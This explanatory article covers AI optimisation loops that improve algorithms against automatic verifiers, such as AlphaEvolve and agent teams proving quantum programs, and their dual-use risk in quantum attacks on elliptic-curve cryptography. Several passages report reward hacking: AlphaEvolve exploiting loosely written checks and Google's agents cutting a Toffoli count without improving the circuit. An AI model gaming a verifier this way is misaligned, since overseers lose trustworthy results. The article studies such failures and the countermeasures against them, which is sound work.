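# Using AI to optimise algorithms against automatic verifiers, and the dual-use risks

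## What does it mean to optimise an algorithm against an automatic verifier?

An algorithm is a fixed procedure for computing something. Many algorithms in daily use could be replaced by versions that give the same answers in fewer steps, or with less memory or energy. People used to find such versions by thinking, sometimes with the help of a search program. Language models now do part of this work. A model proposes a change, an ordinary program checks and scores the result, and the next proposal builds on the best-scoring version so far. This cycle is called an optimisation loop, and the checking program is its verifier.

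The method works wherever a program can check the results, which includes warehouse routes, chip designs, some open problems in mathematics, and some attacks. In 2026 Google published a verifier to prove that it had a secret quantum circuit for attacking a widely used form of cryptography. Other people then used the verifier to score their own circuits and found better ones.

### The parts of the loop

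A loop needs a starting program, or seed, that already does the job, even if it does it badly. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind system of that name only needs the seed to be complete, and the seed can consist of one-line functions that return constants.

The proposer reads the current program and suggests a change. In the simplest design, it is a language model that returns edited code. In more elaborate designs, it is an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools, run code, read the results and choose its next step. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which an agent works on each proposal for up to an hour in an isolated computing environment, where it can write and run its own search programs before submitting the proposal.

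The verifier then runs the candidate and checks whether it is valid. In most of the cases that matter here, it also measures how good the candidate is. The reward function is the automatically computed number that the loop is designed to raise or lower.

Finally, the loop keeps a memory of past attempts and their scores, and picks material from it for the next proposal. Always picking the current best is a poor rule because that candidate may be a dead end. In Ganesan's system, a candidate's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of descendants it already has, so the loop also returns to good candidates that few proposals have built on. The software that supplies the agent with tools, memory, instructions and scoring is called the harness.

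In Novikov and colleagues' division of labour, a person defines "What?" and the system works out "How?". The person's work is mostly writing the verifier.

This kind of loop improves the candidate algorithm and can leave the language model unchanged. A related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses the same sort of automatic check to change the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as refining a model with objectively verifiable criteria, such as the correctness of a mathematical proof.

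### Validity and cost

Most verifiers answer two questions. Validity is whether the output is right. Cost is what the output takes to produce: steps, memory, distance, energy. A fast algorithm that gives wrong answers is worthless, so the usual way to combine the two is to let validity act as a gate:

score(candidate) = cost(candidate) if the candidate is valid, and infinity if it is not.

The loop searches for a lower value of this number, or a higher one when bigger is better. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the aim is to find the largest graph (a set of points joined by lines) with a given property. The verifier runs the candidate program to build a graph, checks whether the graph has the property, and returns its size as the score.

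### A worked example: sorting four numbers

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any input in order. A network for four numbers has four channels, numbered 1 to 4, each carrying one number. The comparator (1,2) compares the numbers on channels 1 and 2 and swaps them if the larger is on channel 1. Because the list doesn't depend on the input, sorting networks are suitable for parallel hardware and for computing on data that several parties want to keep private. The aim is to use as few comparators as possible.

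*Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2014) gives a valid network for four inputs that can serve as the seed. Its six comparators are (1,2), (3,4), (1,4), (1,3), (2,4) and (2,3).

The verifier has to establish that a network sorts every list of four numbers, and there are infinitely many. By the zero-one principle, it only needs to test the 16 strings of four zeros and ones. If a network fails on some list, say by putting a 7 ahead of a 4, we can replace every number above 4 with a 1 and the rest with a 0. A comparator sends the smaller value one way and the larger the other, so the ones and zeros come out where the numbers they replaced did, and a 1 lands ahead of a 0. Any network that fails on some list therefore fails on one of the 16 strings, so a network that sorts all 16 sorts every list.

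Here is a short run of the loop, in which the proposer's only idea is to delete comparators.

| Round | Proposal | Comparators | Strings sorted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The seed | 6 | 16 of 16 | 6 |
| 1 | Seed without (1,2) | 5 | 15 of 16 | rejected |
| 2 | Seed without (1,4) | 5 | 16 of 16 | 5, new best |
| 3 | Round 2 network without (2,3) | 4 | 12 of 16 | rejected |

The first proposal fails only on the string 1011, which it leaves unchanged. The second succeeds because (1,4) was unnecessary. After the first two comparators, (1,3) moves the smallest value to channel 1, (2,4) moves the largest to channel 4, and (2,3) sorts the middle two. The third proposal removes (2,3) and fails on 1010. The first two comparators turn this string into 0101 and the other two change nothing, so the output still has a 1 ahead of a 0. The strings 0101, 0110 and 1001 fail in the same way.

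No later round will do better, because Floyd and Knuth proved in 1966 that four inputs need five comparators. The verifier does not encode this bound, so the loop would keep proposing four-comparator networks and rejecting them until somebody stopped it. There are only 1,296 such networks, so in this case one could test them all.

Without the gate, a poorly chosen penalty could rank invalid networks above valid ones. Suppose the verifier instead gave partial credit, adding 0.1 to the comparator count for each unsorted string. The four-comparator network would score 4.4 and beat the valid network's 5. The empty network, which has no comparators, leaves 11 strings unsorted and would score 1.1, the best of the three. A penalty of 10 per string would rank the valid network first. Improving a score through a flaw like this, without doing the intended task, is called reward hacking.

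### Why finding can be hard while checking is cheap

With nine inputs, the same verifier needs 512 test strings, which a computer can still check almost instantly. The number of candidate networks grows faster. Each comparator can go in 36 places, so there are about 2.2 × 10^37 networks with 24 comparators. Floyd found a valid network with 25 comparators in 1964, but nobody knew whether 24 would be enough until Codish and colleagues showed fifty years later that it was not. Their computation took more than a week on a 144-core cluster, even after they had found ways to discard nearly all the candidates as redundant.

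Checking a given network, finding a good one, and proving that no better one exists differ greatly in difficulty. A loop with this kind of verifier can check networks with little compute, and it uses those checks to search for a good one. It does not prove that the network it finds is optimal, so a loop that has stopped improving may have reached the optimum or may just be stuck.

Ganesan's system ran into this in October 2026, on sorting networks with 31 inputs. The smallest known network, a record since 2017, has 180 comparators, and the proven lower bound is 141. The verifier checked all 2^31 strings, about two billion, in roughly 15 seconds. The search produced a network of 179 comparators that left one string unsorted, so it was not a sorting network and the record stood.

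Each additional input doubles the number of strings to check, so at the same speed 40 inputs would take about two hours and 64 would take about four thousand years. Some methods avoid running every string, but Codish and colleagues note that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all large networks.

### Verifier's law

The difference in difficulty between solving a problem and checking a solution varies a great deal from task to task. AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as the standard example of a task that is slow to solve but trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are far harder to check than to make. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years.

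Wei also points out that people can widen the gap by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. A verifier is this kind of advance work. Once one person has written it, anyone with a copy can check candidates with little effort.

From this Wei draws what the essay names verifier's law. The ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here has five components:

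1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked by how good they are, and not just sorted into right and wrong.

Small sorting networks do very well on the first four. They do less well on the fifth, because there is no intermediate score between 180 comparators and 179 to show that a search is getting closer. One approach in Ganesan's 31-input run fixed the size at 179 and tried to reduce the number of unsorted strings, which served as a substitute score. Some other tasks have no such substitute. A guessed key to a well-designed cipher is very easy to verify, but a guess that is one digit off looks no better than a random one, so a loop that guesses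 keys makes no progress.

Despite its name, the law is a conjecture. Wei offers no scale for measuring verifiability, so "proportional" can't be taken literally. The main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks so far, and nearly all of these meet the first four conditions. But Wei also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable tasks. If nobody ever finds a 179-comparator network, the reason may be that none exists. The law seems sound as a rough guide to where optimisation loops are worth trying, but it is much less useful for predicting whether or when a particular record will fall.

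The law as stated is about training a model, but Wei applies the same reasoning to loops that don't change the model, and describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check. Wei adds that overfitting is not a concern when solving a single open problem, because the solution doesn't need to work on any others.

### One loop, any purpose

*How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes how the logistics company used AlphaEvolve to shorten the routes its workers drive through a warehouse in Poland. The seed was the company's existing routing algorithm. The verifier ran each candidate on 60 tours and scored the average distance travelled per item picked, with penalties for overloading a forklift, missing an order or assigning the same box twice. The winning algorithm improved routing efficiency by 10.4%. Unlike the 16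 strings, the 60 tours are a sample, so a good score is evidence that an algorithm is good, but not proof.

The same loop can optimise a circuit that recovers somebody's secret key. The score becomes the number of resource-intensive operations in the circuit instead of distance per item, and a test that the circuit computes the right thing replaces the forklift penalties. The seed and the task description also change, but the proposer, the memory and the rest of the harness can stay the same. Google sells the loop on these terms. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) tells customers to bring a baseline algorithm and their goals.

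Sometimes the objective changes only in sign. In the 31-input run, an agent accidentally reversed the scoring range, so larger networks scored higher. A 186-comparator network scored 1.0, the 180-comparator record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The verifier still judged validity correctly, and none of the system's automatic checks caught the reversal. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a deliberate case, in which researchers switched a drug-discovery model's objective from minimising toxicity to maximising it and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. The molecules had not been synthesised, but the optimiser had worked as well for maximising toxicity as for minimising it.

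Unlike the other parts of the loop, the proposer might refuse to work on an attack if it recognised one, because developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests. But it may not recognise an attack when its task is to reduce the number of operations in a piece of arithmetic.

Research is called dual use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which used it to stress that the technologies underlying weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. In arms and export control, it usually means technology with both civilian and military uses. The broader sense fits optimisation loops better, since a more efficient attack circuit helps both an attacker and a defender who needs to know how soon to replace a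 cipher. The label alone does not settle much, because scientific knowledge is commonly dual-use, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes. What matters is how much a particular tool adds to what a particular person can already do.

That quantity is uplift: how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means already available. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio,

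U = (performance of a person with AI) / (performance of a person without it),

where the person without AI still has search engines, documents and ordinary software. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that the person does five times as well. If the person could not do the task at all before, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. The word itself is neutral about ends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that whether uplift is good or bad depends on who benefits and to what end, and avoids it as a main label partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

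A language model's uplift is only what it adds to what people can do without it. This baseline needs particular care for optimisation loops, because someone with a good verifier and a conventional search program can already do a good deal. In 1995, for example, Hugues Juillé used simulated evolution, with no language model, to find a 13-input sorting network of 45 comparators, which is still the smallest known.

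## How do the loops work, and what have they achieved?

Optimisation loops differ mainly in where they store what they learn. The earliest stored it in the weights of a neural network that played a single game. Newer ones leave the language model unchanged and store their progress in a population of programs, one file with its version history, or a shared library of proofs. That choice affects how much work each new problem takes and how easily people can read and check the result.

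### Training a network on the reward

Much of the work in graphics and machine learning is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method both on the blocks and within them multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Larger matrices can be split into more layers of blocks in the same way.

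Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for better methods into a game for one player, a system they named AlphaTensor. The board is a three-dimensional table T of zeros and ones, which records which products of input entries go into which entry of the answer. A move stands for one multiplication. The player picks three short lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w, multiplies them out into a table of the same shape as the board, and subtracts it. If the board is all zeros after R moves, then

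T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R,

and the moves spell out an algorithm with R multiplications. Nobody has to test it, because clearing the board guarantees that it is correct.

A game loses one point for each move. If numbers are still on the board at the move limit, it loses further points equal to an upper bound on the number of moves still needed to finish. This is partial credit, which caused problems in the sorting example. It does no harm here because an unfinished game has already used every allowed move, so it always scores below a finished one.

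A neural network takes the board as input, suggests moves and estimates the final score, and a tree search tests the suggested moves. Finished games then become training data for the network. Fawzi and colleagues also trained it on artificial games. Breaking a table into factors is hard, but they could produce as many solved boards as they liked by multiplying random factors together.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications instead of the 49 in Strassen's method, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

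In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues applied the same approach to short sorting programs. Their system, AlphaDev, builds a program one processor instruction at a time and is rewarded for correctness on test inputs and for either short length or low measured running time. They compared its programs with ones that people had derived from sorting networks. AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions instead of 18, and its program for five had 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, both programs had 28.

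One of AlphaDev's savings was to compute the smaller of A and B where the standard program computed the smallest of A, B and C. This gives the same answer with one instruction fewer, because an earlier comparator had already ensured that B was no larger than C. A verifier that counted comparators would not have measured this saving, because it is inside a comparator. AlphaDev's sorting programs for three, four and five numbers are now in LLVM's standard C++ library, which has several million users.

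Both systems took a lot of preparation. Each needed a game designed for its problem, a network suited to that game's boards, and training from scratch.

### Evolving programs with a language model

A language model can write and edit code, so it can propose changes to a program without any training on the problem at hand. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which uses this ability in a loop to improve one short Python function. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for large sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. The search took millions of samples from the model, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

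In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain why searching for a program that generates an object can work better than searching for the object directly. Suppose the aim is a graph on 50 points with as many lines as possible and no closed loop of three or four lines. A conventional search adds or removes one line at a time, and tends to get stuck on a messy graph that no single change improves. The best graph is highly regular, and a short program can generate it. Most of the messy graphs probably have no short program, so a search among short programs is less likely to end up at one of them.

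AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor. It edits whole files in any programming language, and thousands of samples are enough. In outline, it works like this:

```
database = {seed: scores of seed}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = sample(database)
    prompt = task + examples with their scores + parent
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    run child on the tests, easiest first
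    if child does badly on any test: drop it
    otherwise: add child and its scores to database
```

The sampling step draws on two older ideas from evolutionary computing. One is to keep the best program of each of several kinds, so that an unusual program survives even if its score is unremarkable. The other is to split the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately.

The prompt contains the parent, other past programs and their scores, and any background the user supplies, such as equations or whole papers. The language model can also write instructions for itself, which go into a separate database and evolve alongside the programs.

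The model replies with search-and-replace blocks, each giving a piece of existing code and its replacement. Users mark which parts of a file the model may change. In the version that Novikov and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, supplied most of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

Testing in stages saves computing time, since most bad candidates fail an easy test. The system can then spend up to about 100 hours of computing on each candidate that passes. A user can also choose to score candidates on several measures at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results on the one measure they cared about, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied material.

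For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve adds another layer by evolving programs that search for the object. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored on what it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. The final object often comes from a chain of these programs, with early ones making large gains from a crude start and later ones making fine adjustments. The object is easy to check, but it may be hard to interpret how the programs found it. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a general formula instead, they asked for a program that worked at every size and scored it across a range of sizes.

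Novikov and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it and running each variant on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one). In one variant, the model received the same seed program every time, so it couldn't build on earlier results. Other variants left out the background in the prompt, the self-written instructions or the stronger model, or allowed edits only to the part of the file that measures error. All of them did worse than the full system, averaged over three runs. Every variant still used a language model, so the tests don't show how well a conventional evolutionary search would have done with the same computing power.

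The best choice of model depends on the problem. On one inequality, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about a thirtieth as much per word of output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than mixed ones, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied.

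### What AlphaEvolve has found

The main results from 2025, with what each one improved on, are these:

| Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications (Strassen) | 48 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 spheres | 593 |
| Assigning jobs in Google's data centres | The rule then in use | Recovers 0.7% of all computing capacity |
| Dividing up matrix products in Gemini's training | Rule written by experts | 23% faster on average, 1% off total training time |
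| FlashAttention, a core routine in language models | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |

The new matrix method works on blocks, so it can be applied in layers, unlike earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications. Five layers are enough for matrices of 1,024 × 1,024, and at that size using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each layer saves about 10% of the total. But these are multiplications of complex numbers, each of which takes at least three ordinary ones, so the gain is mostly theoretical for matrices of real numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes of matrix product, matched the record in 38, beat it in 14 and fell short in two.

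The data-centre rule is short enough to read. When a job arrives, let c be the share of a machine's free processor time that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms together are smallest when c equals m, so the rule prefers machines where the job uses up processor time and memory evenly. This matters because a machine that has run out of memory can't use its spare processors. AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator, using records of past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested it on recent workloads it had not seen, and measured the 0.7% after Google had put it to work on every machine. That makes it one of the best-supported results in the field. The rule also can't do much damage, because it only ranks machines that can run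 the job.

Google could have used deep reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaTensor, for the scheduling problem. Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve because the rule it found performed better, and because engineers can read, debug and predict a few lines of code more easily than a network. Training a network also has an advantage, since a single AlphaTensor network learned to handle many sizes of matrix and applied tricks from one size to another. Search with a language model relies on a very expensive training run that somebody else has already paid for, which is a large part of why a new problem takes so little preparation. Other researchers have combined search and training by continuing to train the language model while the programs evolved, but Novikov and colleagues think it is still unclear how much this would add at AlphaEvolve's scale.

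In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues published a second round of applications. AlphaEvolve improved a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in the detected genetic variants by 30%. It also changed a neural network that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid, raising the share of cases in which the network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. For molecular simulations on Google's Willow quantum processor, AlphaEvolve suggested circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones.

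Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) say that Google's service proposes new programs, which the customer runs through its own verifier on any machine. The customer then sends back the scores, so Google never needs to hold the verifier.

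The payments company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. Coolblue, an online retailer, cut the error of its demand forecasts by over 5% in about 200 rounds. Google chose to publish these success stories, and both compare the result with the customer's own earlier system. They are good evidence that the method carries over to ordinary business problems, but they don't show how often it works.

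### An agent that edits, runs, and keeps or reverts

A loop can work without a population of programs and with only a small harness. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which has three files that matter. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and nobody changes it. The second is the code that trains a small language model, and the agent may change any of that code. The third contains the user's plain-language instructions for the agent.

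The agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks its validation bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it goes back to the previous version. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

The five-minute limit makes different ideas comparable. A bigger model may learn more from each example, but it gets through fewer examples in the time, so increasing the size helps only if the extra learning per example outweighs the loss of examples. However, the loop finds the best five-minute model for one machine, and its results can't be compared with those from other hardware.

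Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent working for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the larger model took 1.80 hours instead of 2.02 to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On the leaderboard of nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models, matching GPT-2 means beating its score on a fixed set of tests. The larger model is a useful check because the changes could easily have suited only the small model that the agent experimented on.

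This loop keeps only the current best solution, so it can get stuck in the dead ends that AlphaEvolve's database helps to avoid. But an agent can read error messages, fix its own bugs and use earlier runs to decide what to try next.

Classical hyperparameter optimisers tune a fixed list of settings, such as the learning rate, without a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (March 2026) compared them with Karpathy's code-editing agent. With a language model of 27 billion parameters, the agent scored 0.9814 (lower is better), which was competitive with the classical methods but worse than the best of them. With a model of 0.8 billion parameters, it scored 0.9910, and 19% of its runs ran out of memory. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it had far fewer failures (3%) but a similar score, 0.9826. A hybrid of language model and classical optimiser did better than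 the agent alone, scoring 0.9763. The comparison predates Gemini 4, so the ranking may have changed, but it is a reason not to credit the language model with everything a loop achieves.

The harness also contributed to these results. Even this simple one imposes a fixed cycle of experiments, and *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) argues that such structure makes it hard to separate the harness's contribution from the agent's ability.

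The pattern also works outside model training. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) used it to build a program that splits transcripts of Quran recitation into verses, starting from a stub that did nothing. In open autoresearch, anyone's agents can submit candidates to a shared verifier and build on those it accepts. On ECDSA.Fail, for example, the candidates were quantum attack circuits.

### Teams of agents and formal proof

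All these loops rely on running the candidate. Most large quantum programs can't be run, because ordinary computers can't simulate them and no quantum computer is yet big and reliable enough. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (November 2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues at Google avoided this problem by having agents prove their programs correct. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

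The basic statement is a Hoare triple, {Θ} P {Ψ}. For an ordinary program P, it means that if condition Θ holds at the start, P finishes and condition Ψ holds at the end. A quantum state can meet a condition to a degree between 0 and 1, so for a quantum program the triple means that, for every starting state, Ψ holds at the end to at least the degree that Θ held at the start.

A researcher started each project by writing the specification, a Lean file that stated what the program had to do and how to count its cost. The file had gaps for the program, its cost and the two proofs. Once the specification was frozen, several teams of Gemini 4 agents tried to fill the gaps. Some teams had a single agent, and others had specialists for circuit design, error analysis and proof writing. The agents could also use simulations and numerical optimisation to look for ideas.

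Agents can alter files in their own workspace, so passing there is weak evidence that a proof is valid. An independent verifier replays every submission in a clean environment. It checks that the theorems and definitions still match the frozen specification, that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, and that the proved cost equals the claimed cost.

Teams share results through a wiki, which holds the best verified program, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on ideas that failed. A new program normally has to improve on the current best by at least 5% to replace it, so that teams don't spend time adapting to tiny updates. Every four hours the agents hold a conference on a shared forum, where they criticise each other's ideas. Claims made there don't count until somebody has proved them.

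The main results measure resource use as the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory, built from many physical qubits. T gates are a resource-intensive type of operation on error-corrected quantum computers. A Toffoli gate, another common unit of resource use, counts as four T gates.

| Task | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
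|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin, a routine for loading numbers into a quantum state | Over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | Over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows down a fast particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-driven molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

Formal proof contributed little to the arcsin result, the most striking of the figures. Arcsin is a special case that can be computed without the operations that make quantum circuits hard to simulate. The agents first left those operations out, so they could test candidates on an ordinary computer in seconds. This brought the cost down to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times lower than the baseline. Allowing those operations and switching to proofs reduced it by another 11%. The baseline was also a general-purpose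 construction from 2018, so part of the gap may reflect how little work had gone into this routine.

The three simulations are better evidence for the method because nobody could have tested those programs by running them. Their baselines are also recent, and Shirobokov and colleagues made two of them harder to beat by adding later improvements from the literature. For the enzyme, those additions roughly halved the cost the agents had to beat.

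The largest gain in the fusion simulation came from using the fact that at most two electrons, with opposite spins, can occupy the same point. The amount of computation the standard method needs depends on the strongest interaction that the qubits can represent, including in impossible arrangements with many electrons at one point. The agents moved the calculation onto a spatial grid and added a subroutine that limits what the impossible arrangements contribute. The program then needed 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step took 1.42 times as many T gates, and it used 4,338 logical qubits instead of 5,650. In the enzyme simulation, by contrast, the main improvement built on a suggestion that human researchers had already published.

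Shirobokov and colleagues also traced where the ideas came from. Averaged over the three simulations, 61% of the savings came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. The share from other teams ranged from 13% for fusion to 63% for the enzyme. These figures come from sorting the ideas afterwards, not from a comparison with teams that worked alone, so they don't show how much smaller the savings would have been without sharing.

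Even after these reductions, the simulations need far more computing resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will offer. But anyone can check the results today, because Google has published the specifications and the verified programs. By contrast, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A proof or a matrix multiplication algorithm can be checked without reproducing the run that found it.

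### What people still supply, and where the search falls short

In all of these systems, people choose the problem and write the verifier. They must build every property they care about into the scoring or risk reward hacking (InfoQ, 2026). Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loosely written checks. Google's agents found a way to lower their Toffoli count without improving the circuit, which worked until the researchers revised the specification.

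People may also have to find a substitute score, as in the 31-input sorting run. One of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. They scored the distances between the cylinders, which gave better results faster than counting the ones that touched.

The specification also limits the improvements agents can find, however good they are. For the light-driven molecule, Shirobokov and colleagues required the program to be correct on every input, including physically impossible ones, because the baseline was. For the enzyme, they fixed the mathematical form of the problem, which ruled out the kind of change behind several recent advances.

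Across the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of the published result in others. It did best when the score changed smoothly, so that small improvements led towards larger ones. Georgiev and colleagues think it is good at finding results that current mathematics could already reach but nobody had found the time to work out, and probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. They also accept that experts using conventional methods could have matched some of its improvements. But AlphaEvolve let them work on many problems, because setting one up usually took no more than a few hours.

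Like the search for sorting networks, AlphaEvolve finds examples but does not prove general claims about them. Other systems could sometimes help with the proofs. For one problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second Google system proved a formula for its size, and a third translated the proof into Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too difficult for the third system, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

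Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert in the problem, but they don't quantify the improvement. In one case, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated to analyse. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and found a better one that beat the previous record.

Their most telling example concerns Nikodym sets in a finite plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q points. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2). For q = 10,201, the two quantities are roughly 94,000 and 1.03 million.

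Georgiev and colleagues then reran the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve that a set of the smaller size was possible but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually it matched the known result. This is a single case, but it suggests that knowing how good a solution can be helps a search, even with no hint of the method. For an unsolved problem, nobody can normally supply that information unless someone has already found a better solution and announced its size but kept the solution secret.

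## How did a proof meant to hide an attack supply a reward function?

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group announced two quantum circuits, or lists of operations for a quantum computer, that would let a future machine forge Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures with far fewer computing resources than earlier designs. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported the circuits' sizes, but the group kept the circuits secret. To show that they existed, the group published a cryptographic proof and the program that had checked the circuits. That program made it easy to score anyone else's circuit.

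### Signatures from points on a curve

The owner of some bitcoin authorises a payment with a digital signature. Making the signature requires a secret number, the private key, but anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a signature scheme called ECDSA with an elliptic curve named secp256k1. Other elliptic-curve schemes protect web traffic, electronic passports and software updates.

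The curve consists of the points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7, where all arithmetic is modulo p, a fixed prime slightly below 2^256. In other words, only the remainder after division by p counts. Any two points on the curve have a sum that is also on the curve. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, the paper on the contest of that name, give the usual formulas for adding a point A to a different point R:

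λ = (y_R − y_A) / (x_R − x_A)

x′ = λ² − x_R − x_A

y′ = λ(x_A − x′) − y_A

In a toy version with p = 17, R = (5, 8) and A = (1, 5), λ is 3/4. Dividing by 4 means multiplying by its inverse, the number whose product with 4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. That number is 13, because 4 × 13 = 52 = 3 × 17 + 1. So λ = 3 × 13 = 39, which reduces to 5. Then x′ = 25 − 5 − 1 = 19, which reduces to 2, and y′ = 5 × (1 − 2) − 5 = −10, which reduces to 7. The sum is (2, 7).

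With a prime as small as 17, the inverse can be found by trial and error. For a 256-bit prime, computers use a version of Euclid's greatest common divisor algorithm, which shrinks two numbers step by step until one reaches zero.

The standard for secp256k1 also fixes a starting point, G. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point P = kG, meaning G added to itself k times. Repeated doubling reaches P in a few hundred additions, even though k usually has more than 70 digits. Working back from P to k is the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. The best published methods for ordinary computers need about 2^128 steps, far more than any computer can perform.

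### Why point addition dominates the cost

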